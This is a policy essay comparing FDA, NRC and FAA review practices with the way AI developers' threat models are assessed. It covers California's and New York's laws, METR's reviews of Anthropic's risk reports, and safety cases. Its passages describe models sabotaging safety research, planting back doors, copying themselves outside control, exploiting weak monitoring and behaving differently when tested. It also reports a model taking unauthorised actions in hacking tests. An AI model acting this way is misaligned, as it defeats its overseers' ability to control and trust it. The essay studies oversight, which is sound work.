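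The FDA's database page does not make the promise easy to check. In August 2026, the FDA's *Complete Response Letters* page described the collection as running to 2025, although the agency had already added letters from 2026. The page listed the update frequency as "Infrequently". It gave neither the number of letters in the database nor the number the FDA had sent to companies, so readers could not work out what share of rejections was public. The dated letters show that the FDA has sometimes published letters within days or weeks in 2026, but not reliably.

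### What the law protects

FDA rules define a trade secret roughly as a valuable formula, process or device for making a product. Confidential commercial information is broader and covers business data that a company customarily keeps private, such as its plans for a future trial. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records, exempts both from disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such material without legal authority, so an FDA employee redacting a letter has a personal reason to remove too much.

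An FDA regulation generally forbids the agency to reveal that an unapproved application exists unless that is already public, so publishing a letter can break the rule even if the trade secrets are redacted. Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*, report the petition's count of 127 published letters for unapproved applications, of which at least 36 (28%) were the first public sign of the application. If that count is right, the FDA appears to have broken its own rule dozens of times.

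Doubts about the legality of publishing the letters predate the petition. According to The Rheumatologist, Lurie said in 2015 that publication would probably require changing regulations. Rachel Turow, a lawyer quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA to publish CRLs 'promptly' as drugs are rejected* (2025), warned on the day of the September release that it departed far enough from the rules to invite a lawsuit. The FDA argues that information law lets it release redacted letters, and that its scientists' reasoning does not belong to the sponsor. That is a good argument for the policy, but it does not explain how the agency can ignore a regulation still in force. In July 2026 the administration announced plans to propose a rule authorising the releases, which BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) described as the legal foundation the policy had lacked. The target was October,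 though RAPS, an association for regulatory specialists, noted that agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years.

According to BioSpace, the petition mainly asks the FDA to warn a company before publishing a letter, allow ten days for objections, and explain in writing if it overrules them. The company could then ask a court to block the release. The NRC already gives applicants a similar chance, about ten working days, to point out proprietary material before it publishes some of its safety evaluations. The FDA could adopt the petition's procedure and still release letters promptly, provided that a company's silence or a weak objection did not delay them. Dickos and Butler point out that this would not save the agency any work, because staff would still have to propose the redactions and then argue about them.

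### Who gains and who loses

The FDA says publication lets companies avoid each other's mistakes. The petition objects to the same effect, saying it lets competitors use for free the advice that another company spent months and a great deal of money to obtain. For a regulator concerned with safety, the sharing is mostly a benefit, since patients gain nothing when a second company repeats a trial flaw the FDA has already identified. But a company that expects rivals to profit from its failures may be less willing to try something difficult first. The petition identified four letters in which it said the FDA had disclosed sensitive details of clinical deficiencies, so the strongest examples of competitive harm are a small share of the published letters.

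European experience also suggests that companies can tolerate disclosure. The European Medicines Agency publishes assessment reports explaining why it recommended refusing a drug, and DLA Piper points out that companies selling in several countries have dealt with such disclosure for years.

The case for protecting investors is stronger, because the Lurie study documented the problem. PharmaVoice contrasted what Corcept Therapeutics had told investors about the rejection of its Cushing's syndrome drug with what the FDA had written. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, now advises companies to write their press releases assuming that investors will soon see the FDA's letter. Summit, for instance, announced that the FDA wanted proof that the company's drug lengthened patients' lives, and noted that no approved treatment in that setting had provided such proof. Because the letter has been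 published, readers can compare Summit's account with the FDA's.

Outsiders can use the same comparison to hold the FDA to account, because they may notice when reviewers demand evidence from one company that they did not require of another. However, a letter contains only the agency's side, and the sponsor may have a good answer that it cannot give without revealing secrets. Publishing the company's reply alongside the letter, as the NRC does with replies to its written questions, would be fairer to the sponsor and more useful to readers.

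In 2015 Barbara Mintzes, a pharmacy researcher at the University of Sydney, raised a separate reason for doctors to want the letters. The FDA sometimes rejects a new use for a drug that is already on sale. Doctors can still prescribe the drug for that use, and they may not know that the agency found the evidence inadequate unless they see the letter.

Publication could also make reviewers write defensively. A reviewer who expects investors and lawyers to read every sentence may leave out a tentative concern, or write it so vaguely that the company can't act on it. Eva Temkin, a lawyer, has warned that immediate release may hinder discussion between the FDA and sponsors, according to RAPS's *Expert*. NRC staff told NuScale in a public document that the company's earlier answer on boron was inadequate, which suggests that defensive writing is avoidable. But NRC reviewers can also raise early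 doubts in audits, which are less public. The FDA would need a similar private stage and would have to publish only the conclusions.

### Whether publication improves later applications

There is no good evidence yet that publishing deficiencies leads other companies to submit better applications. The FDA says that secrecy caused companies to repeat one another's mistakes, but the studies by Lurie and Chahal measured what companies disclosed, not what their competitors learned. Advice like Hobbs's to read the letters closely shows that people in the industry consider them useful, but a fall in repeated faults would be stronger evidence.

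A researcher could choose a common fault, such as a trial that measures the wrong outcome, and count how often it appeared in applications before and after the FDA published letters criticising it. The researcher could compare these with applications that had faults the agency had not yet publicised. The FDA would have to give the researcher its unpublished letters, because the public ones are not a complete or random sample. Changes in the agency's leadership and staffing would also complicate the comparison, since different reviewers might object to different things.

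It is also too early to expect much effect from the September 2025 release. A large drug trial takes years to plan and run, so most applications that reached the FDA in 2026 relied on trials designed before then. Companies can correct manufacturing faults sooner, but the FDA usually blacks those out.

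## What AI developers now tell governments about their threat models

An AI developer in the United States does not need an agency's approval to release a model, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to send the state some of the results. A few developers also publish long risk reports, AI's nearest equivalent to a reactor company's hazard analysis. A non-profit that works with the developer's permission has done the closest outside checks on those reports.

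### What the documents contain

In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangers it tests for, which results would worry it and how it would respond. The framework serves roughly the same purpose as the NRC's acceptance criteria, except that the developer writes it. With each new model, developers usually publish a model report, often called a system card, that describes the model's abilities and test results. In a risk report, a developer argues that all its models together, as of a stated date, pose little risk of catastrophe.

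Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The report's threat models concern misalignment (AI that acts against its developers' intentions), AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons.

In the misalignment threat model, an AI model with wide access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe. For example, a model could deliberately do poor safety research, plant a back door in code for a future model to use, poison its successors' training data, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

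Anthropic then splits the expected harm into parts and multiplies factors within each, much as an engineer does in a fault tree. But it rates most of the factors in words such as "low" or "somewhat low" rather than numbers, so a reviewer can dispute each rating but can't check the multiplication.

Part of Anthropic's argument concerns a misaligned model trying to do harm from inside the company. Anthropic expects that the model would try many times, many of them on monitored systems, and that staff would notice at least one attempt and prevent the harm. In a hypothetical example, if monitoring catches 30% of attempts, the chance of catching at least one in ten is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). This assumes the attempts are independent. A model with information about where monitoring is weak might make all ten attempts there. If monitoring caught only 1% of attempts there, the chance would fall to about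 10%. An aircraft with two sensors has the same problem when ice can disable both.

Anthropic's first claim, which addresses this problem, is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim, because Anthropic treats the lack of observed severe misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. The company acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes.

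Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post analysing the company's report. Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its screening for chemical and biological weapons. Since its previous report, it had changed its own thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. Under the NRC's 2026 proposal, a reactor company could also suggest its own criteria, but the agency would have to approve them.

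### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties: publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must review their frameworks every year and summarize their catastrophic risk assessment in each model's report, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

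The assessments sent to the Office of Emergency Services cover the developer's internal use of its own models. The developer sends a summary every three months, unless it gives the office another reasonable schedule. This fills an important gap because a company's most capable model may be unreleased, as Model 2 was.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026. The governor had objected that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and model reports required by the two laws as identical.

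| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
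| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General and the new office |
| Who must decide whether the risk analysis is sound | Nobody | Nobody |

The last row shows the biggest difference from nuclear power, aviation and drugs. California can penalise a developer that fails to publish, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework, but a developer that honestly publishes a weak threat model has complied. The fines are also small. SB 53 counts a developer as large if its annual revenue is more than $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

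Enforcing a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its compliance framework, which is separate from its older voluntary policy, covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the framework was weaker than the voluntary policy and contained nothing binding on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the document was necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

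New York's new office has broad power to write rules, so the state could eventually do more than receive documents. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

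The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models under voluntary agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute also does voluntary testing. In nine of 43 runs of one of its hacking tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute reported this on 4 August. Anthropic published its risk report ten days later, before examining the records of those runs.

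### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. It is not a regulator and cannot demand documents, delay a release or refuse approval.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about using its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

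METR next reviewed the misalignment section of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments did not change the reviewers' conclusions.

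Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

If a model poses little risk only because its capabilities are limited, the next model may pose more. METR's review appeared on 20 October, nearly 14 weeks after the date the report covered, and Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 5, in the meantime. The NRC, by contrast, finishes its review before a reactor runs.

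The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, since a description of weak monitoring could help someone evade it. But people who read only the public report got too favourable an impression of the monitoring, and they learned this only because METR had seen both versions.

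METR gained much more access that autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company computers, office space and nearly the same use of internal tools as its own risk assessment team, Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site. Anthropic would have no veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis but could still redact confidential information.

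METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement was more specific than the October reviewers could reach from the report alone.

Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind that review. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely gave its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A reactor company can also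 ask to keep information confidential, but the NRC decides whether to grant the request.

In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, though its criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

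### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

Anthropic also drafted a federal AI safety bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, independent evaluators would assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to notify it of an imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

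Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would let evaluators certify themselves without a licence and would bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for them or defining what counts as a safe model.

To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

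The draft would therefore put the burden of proof on the government, whereas the applicant bears it for a new reactor, airliner or drug. The government might need proof of danger while the company holds the evidence, as happened at Davis-Besse.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that without a licensing system, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. The draft would also override frontier AI laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

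Hashim compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. That bill would also override state laws and require outside evaluators, but it sets standards for those evaluators. Hashim found the draft better on company security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research.

Requiring a court order has some merit, because an agency that can block a model on its own authority could do so for political reasons. Hashim thought Anthropic wrote the draft partly to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. But letting companies appeal to a court after an agency acts could also protect them, without requiring a dangerous model to stay available while the government makes its case.

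Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language but left out some measures the company wanted. Amodei later agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but defended its overall record, including its support for SB 53.

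Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing another bipartisan bill in September. Gold's sources for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. By early December, Congress had passed neither this bill nor the FRONTIER Act.

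## Which review methods carry over to AI threat models

An American agency that had to judge AI threat models could borrow methods from the NRC, the FAA and the FDA, but those methods depend on things that took the older industries decades to build, such as failure records, agreed limits and a legal right to see the data. Illinois has gone further than any other state towards requiring independent checks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that a law Illinois passed in 2026 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028.

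| Method | What it would need | Position in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria set in advance | Agreement on what to measure and how much is too much | Some agreement on what to measure, little on limits |
| Recalculation from raw data | Full test records, and the model with and without its safeguards | Technically easy, but the developer decides who gets access |
| Delegation to private evaluators | Evaluators the developer does not choose, and officials able to check them | Capable evaluators, but developers choose them |
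| Outside panels | Standing members who can see secrets and pick their own subjects | No panel with these rights |
| Reopening after changes | A test for which updates need a new review, and power to pause a model | Incident reports in some states, no test for updates |
| Publication | An agency that decides what stays secret | Developers publish a lot but make most redactions themselves |

### A review plan section for extortion

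The invented section below follows the order of the NRC's Standard Review Plan. In its threat model, an AI model lets an unskilled criminal run an extortion campaign against companies.

> The reviewer examines whether a person without technical training could use the model to extort companies. The review covers each stage of a campaign, from choosing victims to collecting payment, and the safeguards meant to prevent it. Other sections cover skilled attackers and theft of the model itself. The acceptance criteria are: (1) the developer lists the stages of a campaign and describes the help the model can give at each; (2) the developer tested the version customers will use, with the same tools, with the safeguards on and off; (3) outside testers tried to defeat the safeguards, and the developer reports every success; (4) the developer states which changes to the model or its tools would require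 new tests; (5) novices using the model complete a mock campaign at most X percentage points more often than novices using a search engine and ordinary software; (6) the safeguards stop at least Y% of attempts by people trying to get round them; and (7) releasing the model would add no more than Z successful campaigns a year. The reviewer compares the list of stages with police and insurance records of real campaigns, reads a random sample of test transcripts, repeats some tests with different wording, and checks whether one trick defeats several safeguards. For the named version, the reviewer then finds, with reasons, that the developer has met the criteria, that it has not, or that the evidence is insufficient. The finding lapses when the developer makes a change listed under criterion 4.

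A regulator could adopt the first four criteria today, because a reviewer can check them against documents. The reviewer would catch a developer that had tested an old version or overlooked a stage, but these criteria don't limit how dangerous the model may be. The last three would, but X, Y and Z have no agreed values. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that engineers in other industries derive safety requirements from established standards, which AI developers do not yet have. Kalkar and colleagues recommend starting with what evaluators can already measure and adding requirements as reliable methods appear. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information.

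X is the easiest of the three to measure. Suppose 120 novices attempt the mock campaign, 60 with the model and 60 without it. Nine people with the model succeed (15%), and three without it do (5%). The difference is 10 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 21. If X were 15, the best estimate would pass and the upper estimate would fail, as in the fuel cladding example. With 600 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 13, and the model would pass.

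A larger trial cannot determine what X should be, though, because that depends on how much extra crime a society will accept in return for a useful product. Özcan found that government agencies usually make such decisions in the older industries.

Y is harder because criminals adapt. If two safeguards each miss one harmful request in 100 and fail independently, one request in 10,000 gets past both. But once somebody finds and shares a wording that defeats both, nearly every attempt may succeed, whatever rate the developer measured before. Engineers call it a common mode failure when several protections fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, suggest the concept could help reviewers assess AI safeguards.

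The NRC also reviews nuclear plants' defenses against human attackers. It has long specified the kind of attacker a plant must withstand, and tested guards with mock attacks. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), operators can also be liable for harm that a third party causes if their security was inadequate. But an intruder has to get into a particular plant, while a trick that defeats an AI model's safeguards can reach thousands of criminals in a day. A reviewer would therefore have to keep testing the model's safeguards after release.

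Z requires a failure record. New reactors and Concorde also lacked an operating history, but their engineers could work from parts with known failure rates, which threat models lack. Extortion is easier to assess than most threats because criminals already do it, and police and insurers keep records. But a rise in extortion campaigns after a model's release could have other causes. Extortion was already common before the release, as heart attacks were before Vioxx, and here there is no placebo group for comparison.

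### Safety cases and their critics

A regulator that can't specify safety limits can instead ask the developer to argue that its system is safe, as Britain does with nuclear operators. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal to do this for the most capable AI systems. The developer would state an objective, an argument that the system meets it, the evidence, and the conditions under which the argument holds. One sample objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in 10 million per year. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from experience would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event, so the developer has to argue from smaller claims.

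The simplest argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. Developers can support this argument with tests, and METR's October review of Anthropic's models relied mainly on it. But it no longer works once a model is capable enough. In the extortion example, if a model could give novices a great deal of help, its developer would have to argue that its safeguards hold or that it would reliably refuse. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that developers did not yet have well-established methods for supporting such arguments.

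They thought safety cases suited AI better than fixed rules did, because the technology changes quickly and developers know the most about it. They also saw drawbacks: reviewers have to use more judgement, decisions become less consistent, and outsiders may struggle to follow a long technical document that is partly secret. As a compromise, they proposed using rules for well-understood risks and gradually turning the best practices from safety cases into rules for later systems. The NRC's 1975 plan developed in much the same way.

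Feakins and colleagues, who come from the field that developed safety cases, accept the goal but think AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the method. They mainly object that AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished. The developer looks for dangerous behaviour, fails to find it and concludes that the model is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and testing is only one of many steps in showing that it is safe.

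Under one proposal, the developer of a model that might help someone make a weapon would start its safety case with the dangerous material in the training data. The developer would record why it could not remove all of that material, how it trained the model to refuse, which further safeguards it added, and who accepted the remaining risk. This record is meant to keep the safety case from becoming "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. The Nimrod inquiry found much the same fault in the safety case for that aircraft.

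This criticism applies more to later practice than to Buhl and colleagues, who told developers to start the safety case early and keep updating it. Buhl and colleagues also suggested "risk cases", in which a third party argues that the system is dangerous, as a remedy for confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected them. The NuScale review gives some reason to keep the idea, since Shanlai Lu's dissent on boron was in effect a risk case and anticipated a feature of NuScale's next design.

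### Rerunning the developer's tests

Recalculation from raw data should carry over well. The FDA cannot easily repeat a trial on another 4,000 patients, but an evaluator with access to a model can rerun many automated tests in an afternoon. The evaluator needs complete transcripts, not the developer's summary, and the instructions and tools used in each test. The choice of which attempts to count matters as much as it did for Vioxx. A developer might record a novice's campaign as a failure because the test ended after eight hours, when a real criminal would have continued the next day.

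Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives this as one reason why testing only the finished model is not enough. Some of the most severe risks may also arise before release, while the developer is using the model internally. Others depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which an evaluator cannot learn from the model alone.

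The older industries had milder versions of this problem. Boeing's simulator tests left out the alarms that pilots faced in the accidents, and patients in trials often take their medicine more regularly than other patients do. In both cases the test differed from real life, but the product did not behave differently because it was being tested. The closest precedent is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers helped expose this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

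For AI, the equivalent of measuring cars on the road is examining records of ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about models undermining their developers:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
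- The developer would detect it in the model's reasoning.

A model that behaved well only in tests could satisfy the second claim, but the developer would still have to support the other three. A reviewer could compare the extortion test results with what the developer found in accounts it had banned for extortion. If banned users got help that the novices in the tests did not, the tests were too easy to pass.

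### Private evaluators as delegates

The people who understand the newest models best mostly work for the companies that make them. The FAA had the same problem and authorised manufacturers' employees to review designs on its behalf. AI developers are instead bringing in private evaluators, who do similar work but have a separate employer.

Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the principle that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Under one, a team of six will spend four months inside the company with limited access, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI agreed that the team could publicly explain the limits of its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,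 Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but said they fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

These evaluators are more independent than Boeing's delegates because the developer does not set their salaries or manage their careers, but the developer still decides whether to invite them back. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked the rating, which gave the agencies an incentive to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues warn that AI evaluators have the same incentive.

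Developers paying for their own review is a smaller problem than developers choosing their reviewers. The NRC bills applicants by the hour and the FDA charges drug companies fees, but neither lets the company choose its reviewer. Under a similar proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would assign and pay the evaluator. A supervisory body would decide which evaluators were qualified, re-examine a sample of their work and remove those who did it badly. Evaluators could not sell advice to a company they assessed, since they might assess it leniently to win the advisory contract.

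| | FAA delegates at Boeing | AI evaluators now | Kalkar and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Boeing, with FAA approval since the 2020 law | Usually the developer | Fund administrator |
| Who pays | Boeing | Often the developer | All developers, through the fund |
| Who supervises the work | Boeing and the FAA | No regulator | Supervisory body |

State laws supply parts of such a system. California will let evaluators earn an official designation but does not require developers to use them. Illinois requires audits by competent, financially independent auditors but does not specify who decides which auditors qualify. The FRONTIER Act, still before Congress, would require assessments every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department.

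A fund would not enlarge the small pool of expert evaluators, many of whom share friends, employers and ideas about risk with the people they assess. The supervisory body would also need its own technical staff. The FAA's small office overseeing Boeing missed how dangerous MCAS had become, and a government that paid for private evaluations it could not judge would have the same weakness.

It would also have to see everything the evaluators saw, including the kind of evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's November study. Under the proposal, the supervisory body would receive the full report, and the company could not suppress a material finding. That would make a large difference even if the public version stayed the same.

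### Outside panels and publication

An AI panel would need a basis in law, access to confidential documents and freedom to choose its own subjects, all of which the reactor safeguards committee had before the NRC's 2026 rule. The closest equivalent is the scientific panel under the European Union's AI Act, which can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. A panel made up only of frontier model developers would have trouble avoiding conflicts of interest, but many of the assumptions in a threat model are not about AI. A fraud investigator or an insurer may know better than any developer where beginners usually fail in an extortion campaign, and the panel could recruit such people now.

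Publication requires the least new science. A reviewer could report that outside testers defeated the safeguards in 12 of 200 attempts without explaining how. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a public statement of each result and its limits, along with pooled, anonymous data on faults that evaluators keep finding. The pooled data could help developers avoid one another's mistakes, as the FDA hopes its rejection letters will. AI review lacks an official who can refuse a company's redaction request, as the NRC can. The official should agree to withhold details that would help an attacker, but not those that would only embarrass the company.

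### Which updates need a new review

McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety engineering concentrates on the decision to put a product into use and gives later updates less scrutiny. AI developers work much faster, and users can adapt a model after release. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators reassess each new version. That is reasonable for a major release, but reviewers would soon fall behind if they did it for every small change, and METR's October review was already one model behind.

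Under a rule like the NRC's for plant changes, an AI developer would compare each update with written criteria, record its reasoning, and ask for a new review if the update more than minimally increased the risk. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case takes a similar approach. It allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software and for a limited amount of extra training. Beyond those limits, the developer must write a new safety case.

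Such a rule has to cover the model's tools as well as the model. If a developer lets an unchanged model send email and make payments on its own, the model could carry out stages of an extortion campaign that a novice used to do by hand. Treating that change as minor would be comparable to the mistake Boeing made with the 737 MAX's unchanged angle-of-attack sensors. Training can also have unexpected effects, so the developer should rerun at least the cheaper tests before it calls a change minor.

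A regulator can ground an aircraft, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. If reviewers find a hazard in a downloaded model after its release, they can warn the public but cannot remove the hazard.

### Whether AI models should need approval

A government could use most of these methods without requiring approval. Buhl and colleagues suggested that regulators might at first only receive safety cases, with no power to block a release, and add powers if they found evidence of serious risk. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for requiring approval of frontier models, but only after governments have done preparatory work.

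The best argument for requiring approval before release is that it puts the burden of proof on the company while the regulator still has leverage. The FDA had much less leverage over Merck once Vioxx was on sale. An AI developer that needed approval would have to answer a reviewer's questions about its safeguards before release, when the answers could still change the decision.

Licensing could also entrench large firms. An application costing even a small fraction of what NuScale spent on its own could stop a start-up but barely affect a company with billions in revenue. Buhl and colleagues thought developers could bear the cost of safety cases because only a handful of wealthy companies were building frontier models. That reasoning fails if capable models become cheap to build. An exemption for small companies would protect competition, but it would also let a small company release a dangerous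 model without review. Large developers would probably have more influence over the criteria, since they employ most of the experts.

Delaying an AI model can also harm people, as delaying a drug can. If a new model speeds up medical research or helps companies find security flaws before criminals do, holding it back for six months could lead to more deaths or leave more companies open to extortion.

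It is also unclear what an approval would cover. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, but people use the same AI model to write letters, run software and advise patients. McDermid and colleagues note that the same humanoid robot poses quite different risks in a care home and in a factory. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want each finding to apply to a defined service, not to a model in general. That works for a hiring tool but less well for extortion, because the criminal chooses how to use the model.

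The case for requiring approval depends most on whether reviewers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Until X, Y and Z are set, an official would have to approve models based on their paperwork or refuse them on instinct. That is a good reason not to require approval for every threat model yet, but a weaker one when a mistake would be irreversible.

Prior approval is poorly suited to the risk of AI-assisted extortion, because the harm comes one victim at a time, police can observe it, and a developer that controls access to its model can tighten safeguards within days. The case for prior approval is much stronger when a model might help someone start an epidemic, because the failure could be noticed too late to correct.
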